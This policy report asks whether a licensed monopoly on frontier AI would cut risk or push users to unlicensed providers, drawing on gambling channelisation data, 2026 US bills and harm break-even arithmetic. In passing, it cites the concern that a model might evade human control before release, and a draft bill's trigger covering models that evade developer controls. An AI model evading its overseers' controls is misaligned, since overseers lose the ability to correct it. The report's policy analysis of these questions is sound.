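# Would a licensed monopoly on frontier AI reduce risk or push users to unregulated providers?

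## What are a licensed monopoly, channelisation and an unlicensed provider?

In a licensed monopoly, a government gives one company the sole right to supply a product and tries to keep others out. Governments have used this approach for alcohol, lotteries and casinos, usually on the argument that one closely supervised supplier does less harm than many loosely supervised ones. Some people now propose something similar for the most capable artificial intelligence, with one sanctioned developer or a short list of licensees.

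Finland's gambling market shows the difficulty. Only the state-owned company Veikkaus may offer gambling on the mainland, and Finnish law can regulate it tightly, for instance by forbidding it to advertise its riskier games. But Finns can also open accounts at foreign casino sites, where none of those rules apply. This is not an offence, according to *General information on the gambling system reform* from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health. The monopoly therefore gives the government a great deal of control over one company but almost none over people who gamble elsewhere. That may be a worthwhile trade-off if few people do so, but if many do, the government could end up with less control than it would have had over a dozen licensed companies. It also matters who gambles elsewhere, and people with gambling problems are especially likely to do so, according to *A licensing system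 alone will not solve the problems*, a statement by the Finnish competition authority (FCCA).

### Regimes and the providers outside them

In a monopoly regime, such as Finland's, one company, usually state-owned, is the only legal provider. In a licensing regime, any company that meets set conditions, or a limited number of companies, may provide the service legally. The Netherlands has had a licensing regime for online gambling since October 2021. *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), a half-yearly report by the Dutch gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa), counted 31 licence-holders at the end of 2025, of which 27 were trading. Before letting a player in, each must check a national register of people who have excluded themselves from gambling. Each must also store its betting data in a vault that the regulator draws data from.

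Monopoly and competitive licensing regimes overlap, since an exclusive licence is a licence with one holder. Finland plans to open online betting and online casino games to licensed competitors from 2027, while Veikkaus keeps lotteries, football pools and physical slot machines under an exclusive licence that runs for ten years at a time.

An unlicensed provider serves a country's users without that country's authorisation, often from abroad. An example is a casino site licensed in Malta that accepts Finnish players. The word "unlicensed" can mislead, since Malta still regulates that site. In *Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling*, Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues (2026) separate a "grey" market, which in Europe includes sites licensed in another European Economic Area country, from a "black" market of operators with no European licence. They find that places hosting offshore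 sites tend to have weaker rules on age limits, consumer protection and data privacy. People who have excluded themselves from every legal site at home can still play on offshore ones.

### Frontier and open-weight models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but no longer is, so the models covered by any law on frontier AI would change over time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that did much to establish the term in policy debate, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because developers cannot reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will have, and a rule that required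 proof would come too late. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first practical test, but acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, also called parameters, which are a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, is an example. Once people have downloaded such a model, there may be no provider involved in its use.

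In this report, a licence is permission from the state that a company needs in order to operate. In AI, the word can also mean the terms of use that developers often attach to models they publish, which are a contract between the developer and whoever downloads the model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examines terms that forbid particular uses.

### The channelisation rate

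Gambling regulators measure how well they keep people inside the legal system with the channelisation rate (sometimes called the "channelling rate"), which is the share of a country's gambling that takes place with legally authorised providers. Most estimates calculate this share from gross gambling revenue, which is stakes minus the winnings paid out. This is the amount that players lose and providers earn before costs.

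Suppose gamblers in a country lose 100 million euros in a year, 84 million on licensed sites and 16 million on unlicensed ones. The channelisation rate is the licensed share, 84 percent. The other 16 million reflects leakage, which is use that moves to or stays with unlicensed providers when the law restricts legal supply.

The channelisation rate can rise without anyone returning from unlicensed sites. If licensed sites double their takings to 168 million, the rate rises to 91 percent even if unlicensed sites still take 16 million.

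Finland's ministry defines the channelisation rate by stakes instead of losses. This affects the result because games pay back very different fractions of the money staked. If players stake 100 million on a licensed lottery that returns half of it in prizes, and another 100 million at unlicensed online casinos that return 95 percent, the rate is 50 percent by stakes. By losses, it is 50 / (50 + 5), or about 91 percent.

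The rate can differ even more depending on whether it counts money or players. Suppose the country with 100 million euros in losses has a million players. Of these, 990,000 use licensed sites and lose about 85 euros each, or 84 million in total, while 10,000 heavy players use unlicensed sites and lose 1,600 euros each, or 16 million in total. The rate is still 84 percent by revenue but 99 percent by players, and a minister could truthfully quote either figure.

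The Dutch market is an extreme example of this pattern. For the second half of 2025, Ksa put the channelisation rate at 91 or 95 percent by players, depending on how one counts people who use both kinds of site, and at 53 percent by revenue. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports a later Ksa figure of about 59 percent by revenue for all of 2025. Ksa infers that people who play illegally lose considerably more on average. In an average month, about 500,000 people used legal sites and about 50,000 used illegal ones, with 20,000 in both groups. If the 50,000 account for 47 percent of losses and the 500,000 for 53 percent, the average user of illegal sites loses roughly nine times as much on them as the average user of legal sites loses on those. That multiple is doubtful because the head counts come from a consumer panel with only about 300 gamblers,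 so the 50,000 figure rests on about thirty people. Ksa also estimates illegal revenue from the volume of Google searches for illegal sites.

Still, the direction is plausible, because most gambling revenue comes from a few customers. Ksa's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* (2026) found that before October 2024 just 3.9 percent of accounts at licensed Dutch sites lost more than 1,000 euros a month, and that these accounts brought in 74 percent of revenue. (The average player held about two and a half accounts, so 3.9 percent is not the share of players.) When a few such customers leave, the rate by revenue drops sharply while the rate by players hardly changes.

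Something similar may have happened next. In October 2024 Ksa began expecting operators to block a player's further deposits once they passed 700 euros net in a month, or 300 for those under 24, unless the player could evidently afford more. By May 2025 licensed revenue was 16 percent below its level of the previous September. Google searches for the hundred most popular illegal sites were 23 percent higher after the change than before. The share of players who used only legal sites averaged 93 percent in early 2025, with no significant fall. Part of the missing revenue was money that players no longer lost anywhere, which was the rule's purpose, and part probably went to illegal sites. Ksa could not yet tell how much, because it had no reliable way to estimate spending from searches.

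### Why gambling is a useful comparison

Online gambling resembles AI services in the way that matters most for a monopoly, because both are delivered over the internet and a foreign supplier needs no shop, warehouse or customs clearance. Marionneau and colleagues put the number of active gambling websites at more than 6,000. They write that national regulators have no legal means to control what offshore sites offer, whom they admit or how they advertise. Michel Groothuizen, Ksa's chairman, called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator can beat a black market that crosses borders (Tupikova 2026, *KSA Chairman*). A month later, he said that Ksa hardly ever collects the fines it imposes on illegal operators (Tupikova 2026, *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google*).

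A regulator in that position has to work through whatever it can still reach. Finland and Norway block payments to offshore gambling companies, and Denmark blocks their websites. The banks and internet providers that carry out these orders are choke points, meaning scarce inputs or intermediaries through which a government can enforce a ban. For AI, the most discussed choke point is the supply of advanced chips.

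Governments have also changed their gambling regimes repeatedly, so researchers can compare them. Denmark and Sweden moved from monopoly to licensing, and Finland is now doing the same. Norway kept its monopoly and made it harder to gamble outside it. Because the Nordic countries have similar incomes, institutions and habits, Marionneau and colleagues treat them as a natural setting for comparing the two systems.

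Harm also has a standard measure, the Problem Gambling Severity Index. It consists of nine questions about a person's gambling, such as whether she has bet more than she could afford, and each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("always"). A total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling, which is gambling that seriously harms the player's life, and a total from 1 to 7 means the player is "at risk". In a Dutch survey of spring 2025, 9 percent of online gamblers scored 8 or more.

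The comparison with gambling is limited because people can download some AI models and run them at home, and because a weapon designed with AI would endanger strangers in a way that one gambler's losses do not.

### What an AI licence could cover

A rule that reserves frontier AI for licensed companies must specify whether training, release or use needs the licence. Training sets a model's weights, using thousands of chips. Release makes the finished model available, either by publishing its weights or by selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. Use is whatever the customer then does with the model.

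Mark and Scher (2025) make a similar division in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI. They examine approval regulation, under which a company must show the government that a product is safe before it may build or sell it, and consider separate approvals for training, publishing weights and API access. Older industries already divide permission similarly. In the United States, a company needs one permit to construct a nuclear reactor and a separate licence to operate it. An aircraft maker needs approval for a design and then a second approval to manufacture copies.

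Early American calls for AI licensing mostly concerned release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier models, quotes Senate testimony by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted guarantees of security before companies deploy their models. Anderljung and colleagues went further and suggested licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The dangers they list are a reason to license development too. A thief can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and a model able to evade human control might do so before release.

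Rules on use, by contrast, apply to the purpose rather than the model. The European Union's AI Act bans some applications, including certain government uses of biometric identification in public places, and sets conditions, such as human oversight, for others it treats as high-risk.

Whether the monopoly covers training, release or use determines who can leave the licensed provider and whether doing so is illegal. If a government grants one company the sole right to train frontier models but restricts nothing else, every other laboratory in the country must close its frontier programme. Residents may still subscribe to a foreign model or download an open-weight one, just as a Finn may lawfully play at a Maltese casino. If the monopoly also covers release, and the law extends to foreign sellers, those sellers become unlicensed providers and the government has to find a choke point where it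 can block them. A ban on using unlicensed models would apply to people within the government's own jurisdiction, but officials would have to find out what millions of them run on their own machines.

Mark and Scher expect the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to cover the algorithms behind a model and the text that people write with its help, but probably not the weights. If they are right, requiring a licence to publish weights would be easier to defend in court than restricting what users may write with a model.

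A government can also set a different regime for each stage. It could entrust all training to one organisation, as a centralised project, and license a dozen companies to sell access to the resulting models.

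## Who proposes a single frontier AI developer, or only a few?

No government has granted any organisation a legal monopoly on frontier AI. Several companies in the United States and several in China compete to build the strongest models. The proposals for a single developer have come from researchers and from a commission that advises the US Congress. Members of Congress published several frontier AI bills in 2026, and the one closest to a licensing regime would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. None of the bills would limit the number of developers.

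### One developer for the world, or for one country

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most restrictive proposal. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. An international consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member governments would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to this and what laws they would need to enforce it. Those are large gaps, because any country that stayed out could host the developers that members had closed down.

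In the United States, the best-known call for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In its 2024 report, quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret, military-run wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The commission asked for less than the state monopoly this name suggests. It asked Congress for multi-year contracts and funding for leading AI and cloud companies, and for top priority under the rules that decide who gets defence supplies first. Companies outside the programme could have carried on, although they might have waited longer for chips.

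Hastings-Woodhouse examines a stricter version, in which the US government brings all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to examine how the government could limit the danger if it did this, but takes no position on whether it should. Congress would set up a board of technical experts legally empowered to approve or refuse the training of each new model. The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed beforehand. The board would oversee the project roughly as a gambling regulator oversees a state-owned operator.

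The government might achieve this without a law against private training. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and control how suppliers distribute the necessary materials. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president could use these powers to claim the available computing resources for the government project. AI companies would stay in private hands but lack the chips to train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The method would also work only on chips that the US government can allocate.

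A monopoly on developing frontier AI need not extend to selling it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought outlines a design in which one project trains the models and many companies adapt them and compete to sell access. The law could also restrict the project itself, for instance by forbidding it to pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. Forethought's researchers tentatively think centralisation would do more harm than good by concentrating power, and they offer this design as a way to soften the effects of a monopoly they would rather avoid.

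### An allied project that absorbs its rivals

A partnership between governments and companies could reach a similar end more slowly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint frontier project led by the United States and its allies. The partners would agree on a pilot and run it, then increase their investment as the results justified it. The partnership would fold in the remaining projects in the fourth phase, so private developers would keep their own programmes for some time. In the fifth and final phase, it would seek agreements with adversaries, whose developers would remain outside at least until then.

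The partnership is one of four institutions Belfield describes, and two of the others would handle enforcement. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country regulated its frontier developers adequately. Under an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips.

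Belfield argues that the chip supply chain suits this purpose better than the nuclear supply chain. Each nuclear-related good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield still expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The argument assumes that better models will keep requiring more computing power. If developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips, or spread the work over many small data centres, controlling the chip supply would be much less effective.

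### Licences for a few large developers

Licensing leaves several developers in business and makes each answer to a regulator. Anderljung and colleagues backed the idea in 2023, as did OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework that included licences from an independent oversight body. Congress did not adopt it. Three years later the two senators were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

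Belfield shows how a full licensing regime could grow out of modest rules. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government before a large training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. Eventually the regulator would have to approve the run, as regulators already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The regulator would also have to approve the model before release, and could demand further training or stronger safeguards if tests did not show that the model was safe enough.

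Enforcement would again depend on chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them for a frontier training run. To catch secret runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

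Belfield's domestic scheme does not limit the number of licences. There would still be few licensees, because few companies can afford frontier training. Belfield expects regulators to deal with five to ten of the world's largest companies. The largest training run that Belfield considers possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. It would need tens of millions of chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people. The total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars, and the paperwork for a licence would add very little to that.

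The threshold matters more than the cost of compliance. Governments have often set the threshold for extra rules at 10²⁶ operations, about five times what it took to train GPT-4. Belfield intends the threshold to rise over time so that the rules still cover only a few systems. If it stayed fixed while computing power became cheaper, more companies would need a licence, including some much less able to afford a compliance department. The rules could then unintentionally exclude smaller developers.

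A large market can also operate under approval rules. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion. Chinese regulators have registered hundreds of services. Like the Dutch gambling regime, these rules control entry without capping the number of providers.

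### What the United States has now

The United States has no licensing law for frontier AI. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order says explicitly that it does not create a licensing requirement.

In practice the government has gone further. Within days of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

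This description is reasonable, because a company that has seen the government stop a rival's model has good reason to submit its own and wait for an answer. But a formal licence usually comes with published criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose how the framework worked, so outsiders cannot tell what standards a model has to meet, or whether two companies with similar models would get the same treatment.

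The White House's SI Force has since also demanded that frontier developers hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws, which focus on transparency, published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

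### The federal bills of 2026

Three bills had become the main contenders by early December. Hashim and colleagues compare them and find that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ over whether a developer needs permission in advance and over who does the testing.

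The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July after an earlier draft met resistance over its plan to override state laws on AI development for three years. The July version would license auditors rather than developers, with a new Under Secretary of Commerce licensing private bodies to check developers' safety work, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office.

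Obligations under that version rose with size, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with 50 million dollars in revenue and a billion dollars in AI development spending over three years would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. This would concentrate regulation on a few companies without closing the market to others. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues note that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

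Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations rather than the government doing the tests. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the main change for developers would be that a statutory procedure replaces an informal one. Any company whose model passed could release it, so the bill resembles the Dutch approach to online gambling more than the Finnish one.

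The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the developer released them or even used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company improved its models or how much it invested in developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

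The SAFE AI Act could therefore allow a company to operate but prevent it from building what it wanted. The act would slow every developer it covers, whereas a monopoly would close all but one and leave that one free to develop. The sponsors describe their proposal as a floor for state law, so states could add stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

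None of the three has become law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

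Some other proposals concern only the power to shut down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

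Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a narrower power in a draft bill that it circulated privately in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

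The draft drew strong criticism from safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent", since a model that would help someone make a biological weapon next year might pose a grave risk without posing an imminent one. The July text of the FRONTIER Act used the same figures of 50 people and a billion dollars to define catastrophic risk, but called for a "foreseeable and material risk" (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The two passages serve different purposes, however, because the Act's definition sets out what developers must guard against. Anthropic has said it will revise its draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after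 a safety backlash*.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress probably has the power to create a legal monopoly on frontier training, since it has done something similar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government sole ownership of fissile material and of the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own nuclear reactors until a 1954 act introduced licences.

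Courts have treated some computer code as speech, so restricting it raises a legal problem that restricting uranium does not. The closest precedent concerns export controls, the tool the Commerce Department used in June 2026. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, which required a licence under US export rules. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning an official veto over speech before publication. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so the question has never been fully settled.

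The panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, which supports Mark and Scher's expectation that the First Amendment will probably not protect weights. In 2001, another appeals court reasoned similarly when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. A regulator could use the same reasoning to refuse permission to publish weights because the model could help to make a weapon, but not because of the model's political opinions.

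Even where the First Amendment does apply, a licence can be lawful if the procedure is fair. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to make a ban final and bear the burden of proof there. It later ruled that officials may not have unlimited discretion over who gets a permit to speak. A statute with clear criteria and prompt judicial review would meet these tests more easily than an informal arrangement whose terms officials will not disclose.

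Courts have sometimes accepted restraints on information about weapons. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication had printed similar material. The precedent helps those who want to license the publication of dangerous models, but it also shows how quickly such a restraint can lose its purpose once the same information is available elsewhere.

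A single government project would also raise questions about property, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Buying out the leading AI companies would be enormously expensive. Forbidding them to train frontier models would be cheaper, since courts seldom award compensation when a regulation merely lowers the value of a business. Companies would still argue that a ban designed to give their market to a state project amounted to a taking that required compensation.

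The president would have less room to act alone. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. A president who diverted the chip supply to a government project, and so shut down private frontier training, would face the same objection. The outcome would depend on whether judges read the Defense Production Act as broadly as its wording seems to allow.

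## When does restricting legal supply reduce total harm?

A law that allowed only one frontier developer, or a few, would close services that people now use legally. Some users would switch to a remaining legal service, some would stop using these services, and some would go to providers outside the law. Gambling regulators see the same responses when they tighten their rules. Whether total harm falls depends on how much use moves outside the legal market and how much more harm it does there.

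### The break-even condition

Suppose legal use of a product totals L units, and each unit does one unit of harm. For gambling, a unit of use could be a euro lost or an hour of play. A restriction removes M of these units. A fraction d of them (the diversion share) moves to unlicensed providers, and the rest stops. Each unit that moves does r times as much harm as before (r is the relative harm).

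Suppose legal use causes harm L before the restriction, and the use that the restriction removes accounts for M of that harm. The remaining legal use then causes L − M. If a share d of the removed use moves to unlicensed providers, where it is r times as harmful, it causes d × M × r. Total harm changes by M × (d × r − 1), so the restriction reduces harm only if d × r is less than 1. If half of the removed use moves, the restriction reduces harm only if unlicensed use is less than twice as harmful as legal use. If a tenth moves, unlicensed use can be almost ten times as harmful. Unlicensed use that existed beforehand doesn't affect the result because it adds the same amount to total harm before and after.

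If a restriction removes 40 of 100 units of legal use and half of those move to unlicensed providers, 60 legal units and 20 unlicensed ones remain. With one unit of harm per legal unit and r per unlicensed unit, total harm rises from 100 to 60 + 60 = 120 if r is 3, but falls to 60 + 30 = 90 if r is 1.5. The channelisation rate, which is the legal share of remaining use, is 60 / 80, or 75 percent, in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether the restriction reduced harm. Nor does it show the diversion share, which is the proportion of removed use that moves to unlicensed providers. A restriction that removed 25 units, all of which moved, would also produce a rate of 75 percent, but with r at 1.5 harm would rise to 112.5.

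Supporters of a monopoly usually also expect the government to make the remaining provider safer. If the restriction makes each of the 60 remaining legal units 20 percent less harmful, they do 48 units of harm instead of 60.

| Total harm, starting from 100 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units removed, half of them move | 90 | 120 |
| The same, and remaining legal use is 20 percent safer | 78 | 108 |

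The extra safety raises the break-even point, so in this example d × r can reach 1.3 before harm increases. If the restriction had removed only 10 units and made the other 90 safer, d × r could reach 2.8. Strict supervision therefore reduces harm most when it makes the product safer for many people and drives few away. The added safety counts in favour of a monopoly only if the government could not have required the same of a dozen licence-holders.

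Making a product safer can also attract users. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), written about tobacco, uses a formula from the drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm is harm per use, times the amount each user consumes, times the number of users. Reducing harm per use can increase the other two factors, because people who think a product is safer have less reason to avoid it or quit. In the example, a 25 percent increase in legal use, from 60 units to 75, would cancel the entire benefit of a 20 percent reduction in harm per use.

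### Opening a monopoly to competition

The same calculation applies to opening a market. If a government licenses competitors and they win S units of use from unlicensed sites, harm falls by S × (r − 1). If they also create N units of new use, harm rises by N. Opening the market reduces harm only if S × (r − 1) is greater than N.

Suppose a restricted market has 60 legal and 20 unlicensed units of use, and licensing brings back all 20 unlicensed units and adds 20 new ones. If an unlicensed unit does three times the harm of a legal one (r = 3), the returning use cuts harm by 40 and the new use adds 20, so total harm falls from 120 to 100. If r is 1.5, the returning use cuts harm by only 10, and the total rises from 90 to 100. The channelisation rate, the share of use that is legal, rises from 75 to 100 percent in both cases, so a government might well announce a success even when total harm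 has risen.

The new use could come from several sources. In *Pohjoismaiset rahapelijärjestelmät ja niiden vaikutukset*, a comparison of the Nordic gambling systems, Karjalainen, Koskinen and colleagues (2024) expect competition to change payout rates, odds, the choice of games and marketing. Companies that advertise to take customers from one another also reach people who do not gamble. The comparison cites a 2022 study by He and Klein as reliable evidence that gambling advertising increases sales, but finds hardly any research that could establish the effect of advertising on harm.

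A government can instead keep its monopoly and make unlicensed sites harder to use, for example by blocking payments. Karjalainen and colleagues point out that some players will then move to the monopoly's games and others will play less or stop. As long as r is above 1, harm falls by r − 1 for each unit that moves to the monopoly and by r for each unit no longer played. If r is 3, blocking removes 10 of the 20 unlicensed units in the example, and half of those 10 move to the monopoly, harm falls by 25. The main exception is when a player gets around the block by finding a worse site.

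### Why a monopoly loses users

The diversion share depends partly on what the monopoly charges. In the standard economic account, set out in White's *Market Power and Market Definition in Monopolization Cases* (2007), a profit-seeking monopolist charges more and sells less than competing companies with the same costs would. In gambling, the price is the share of stakes that the operator keeps, so a slot game that pays back 90 percent costs the player twice as much per euro staked as one that pays back 95 percent. A monopolist also has less reason to add products, since many buyers of a new product would otherwise have bought one of its existing ones.

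White then adds a fringe of small rivals that sell the same product at higher cost and supply more of it as the price rises. The large company can serve only the demand left after the fringe has supplied its share, which economists call residual demand. To see how this limits the large company's power, suppose people want 100 − P units at a price of P euros and each unit costs the company 20 euros to supply.

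- If many companies had that cost, competition would push the price down to 20 and people would use 80 units.
- A monopolist with no rivals would charge 60, the price that maximises its profit, and sell 40 units.
- If a fringe supplies P − 30 units at any price above 30, the large company's residual demand is 130 − 2P. Its best price falls to 42.50, at which it sells 45 units and the fringe sells 12.5.

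Compared with competition, the monopoly facing a fringe cuts legal use by 35 units, of which 12.5 move to unlicensed providers. The diversion share is 12.5 / 35, or about 0.36, so the monopoly does less total harm than competition if unlicensed use is less than 2.8 times as harmful as legal use. The fringe also undoes much of the reduction in total use. People consume 57.5 units, compared with the 40 the monopolist would sell without rivals.

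Online rivals may limit a monopolist more than the model suggests. A website can serve thousands of extra customers at little cost, and an unlicensed one may avoid gambling taxes and the expense of checking on its players, so it may not be the high-cost supplier the model assumes. If unlicensed sites could serve everyone at 35 euros, the monopolist would have to match that price to keep its customers, and would sell 65 units. A government that relied on high prices to discourage use would first have to make those sites harder or more expensive to reach. Kaplow (1982), in *The Accuracy of Traditional Market Power Analysis and a Direct Adjustment Alternative*, summarises a similar earlier analysis by William Landes and Richard Posner, in which a company's power over price depends on its market share, the available substitutes, the output of fringe companies and the entry of new ones.

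Economists usually count a monopolist's lower output as a loss to society, but it can be a gain if the product is harmful. Buchanan (1972) used this kind of reasoning in *Defense of Organized Crime* to argue that law enforcement benefits from some monopoly in crime. Sisk (1982) examined the argument in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* by treating corrupt police as suppliers who sell criminals the right to operate in their area. Anyone who takes a share of the proceeds may prefer higher sales.

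Governments that own gambling companies face this conflict too, because their revenue rises when people gamble more. Karjalainen and colleagues describe a 2010 ruling, *Carmen Media*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot justify restrictions as a way of reducing gambling while encouraging people to gamble in order to raise money.

### Products for which researchers have estimates

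American restrictions on flavoured e-cigarettes offer an unusually direct test, because researchers have estimated both d and r. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) compares trends in states with and without restrictions, using surveys of about 377,000 people aged 18 to 29. In states with restrictions, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, relative to states without restrictions. The rise in daily smoking was 0.61 times the fall in daily vaping, or 0.88 times when the researchers weighted the survey to match the population.

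They also cite a survey of experts, whose average estimate was that vaping does 37 percent as much damage to healthy life expectancy as smoking, with a median of 25 percent. These figures make smoking 2.7 or 4 times as harmful as vaping, which puts d × r between about 1.7 and 3.5. The restrictions therefore probably increased harm in this age group. But if sampling error in the estimates of smoking and vaping exaggerated the rise in smoking and understated the fall in vaping, d could be about 0.2 and d × r below 1. The result also depends heavily on how long the extra smokers continue, because people who quit before 35 live almost as long as those who never smoked.

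The rise may have another explanation. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* found a similar pattern among young adults, but noted that smoking was already uncommon in the states that adopted restrictions, so it may have had less room to fall there. Friedman and colleagues had tested a similar possibility by excluding the ten states where smoking was most common at the start, and still found an increase. Cigarettes are also legal and sold in ordinary shops, so switching to them is probably easier than switching to an illegal product.

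In 2010 the manufacturer of the prescription painkiller OxyContin replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began to rise the following month, and rose faster where people had previously had more access to heroin and prescription opioids. A heroin death replaced each opioid death that the change prevented. In terms of deaths, d × r was about 1, which the researchers could learn without measuring d and r separately.

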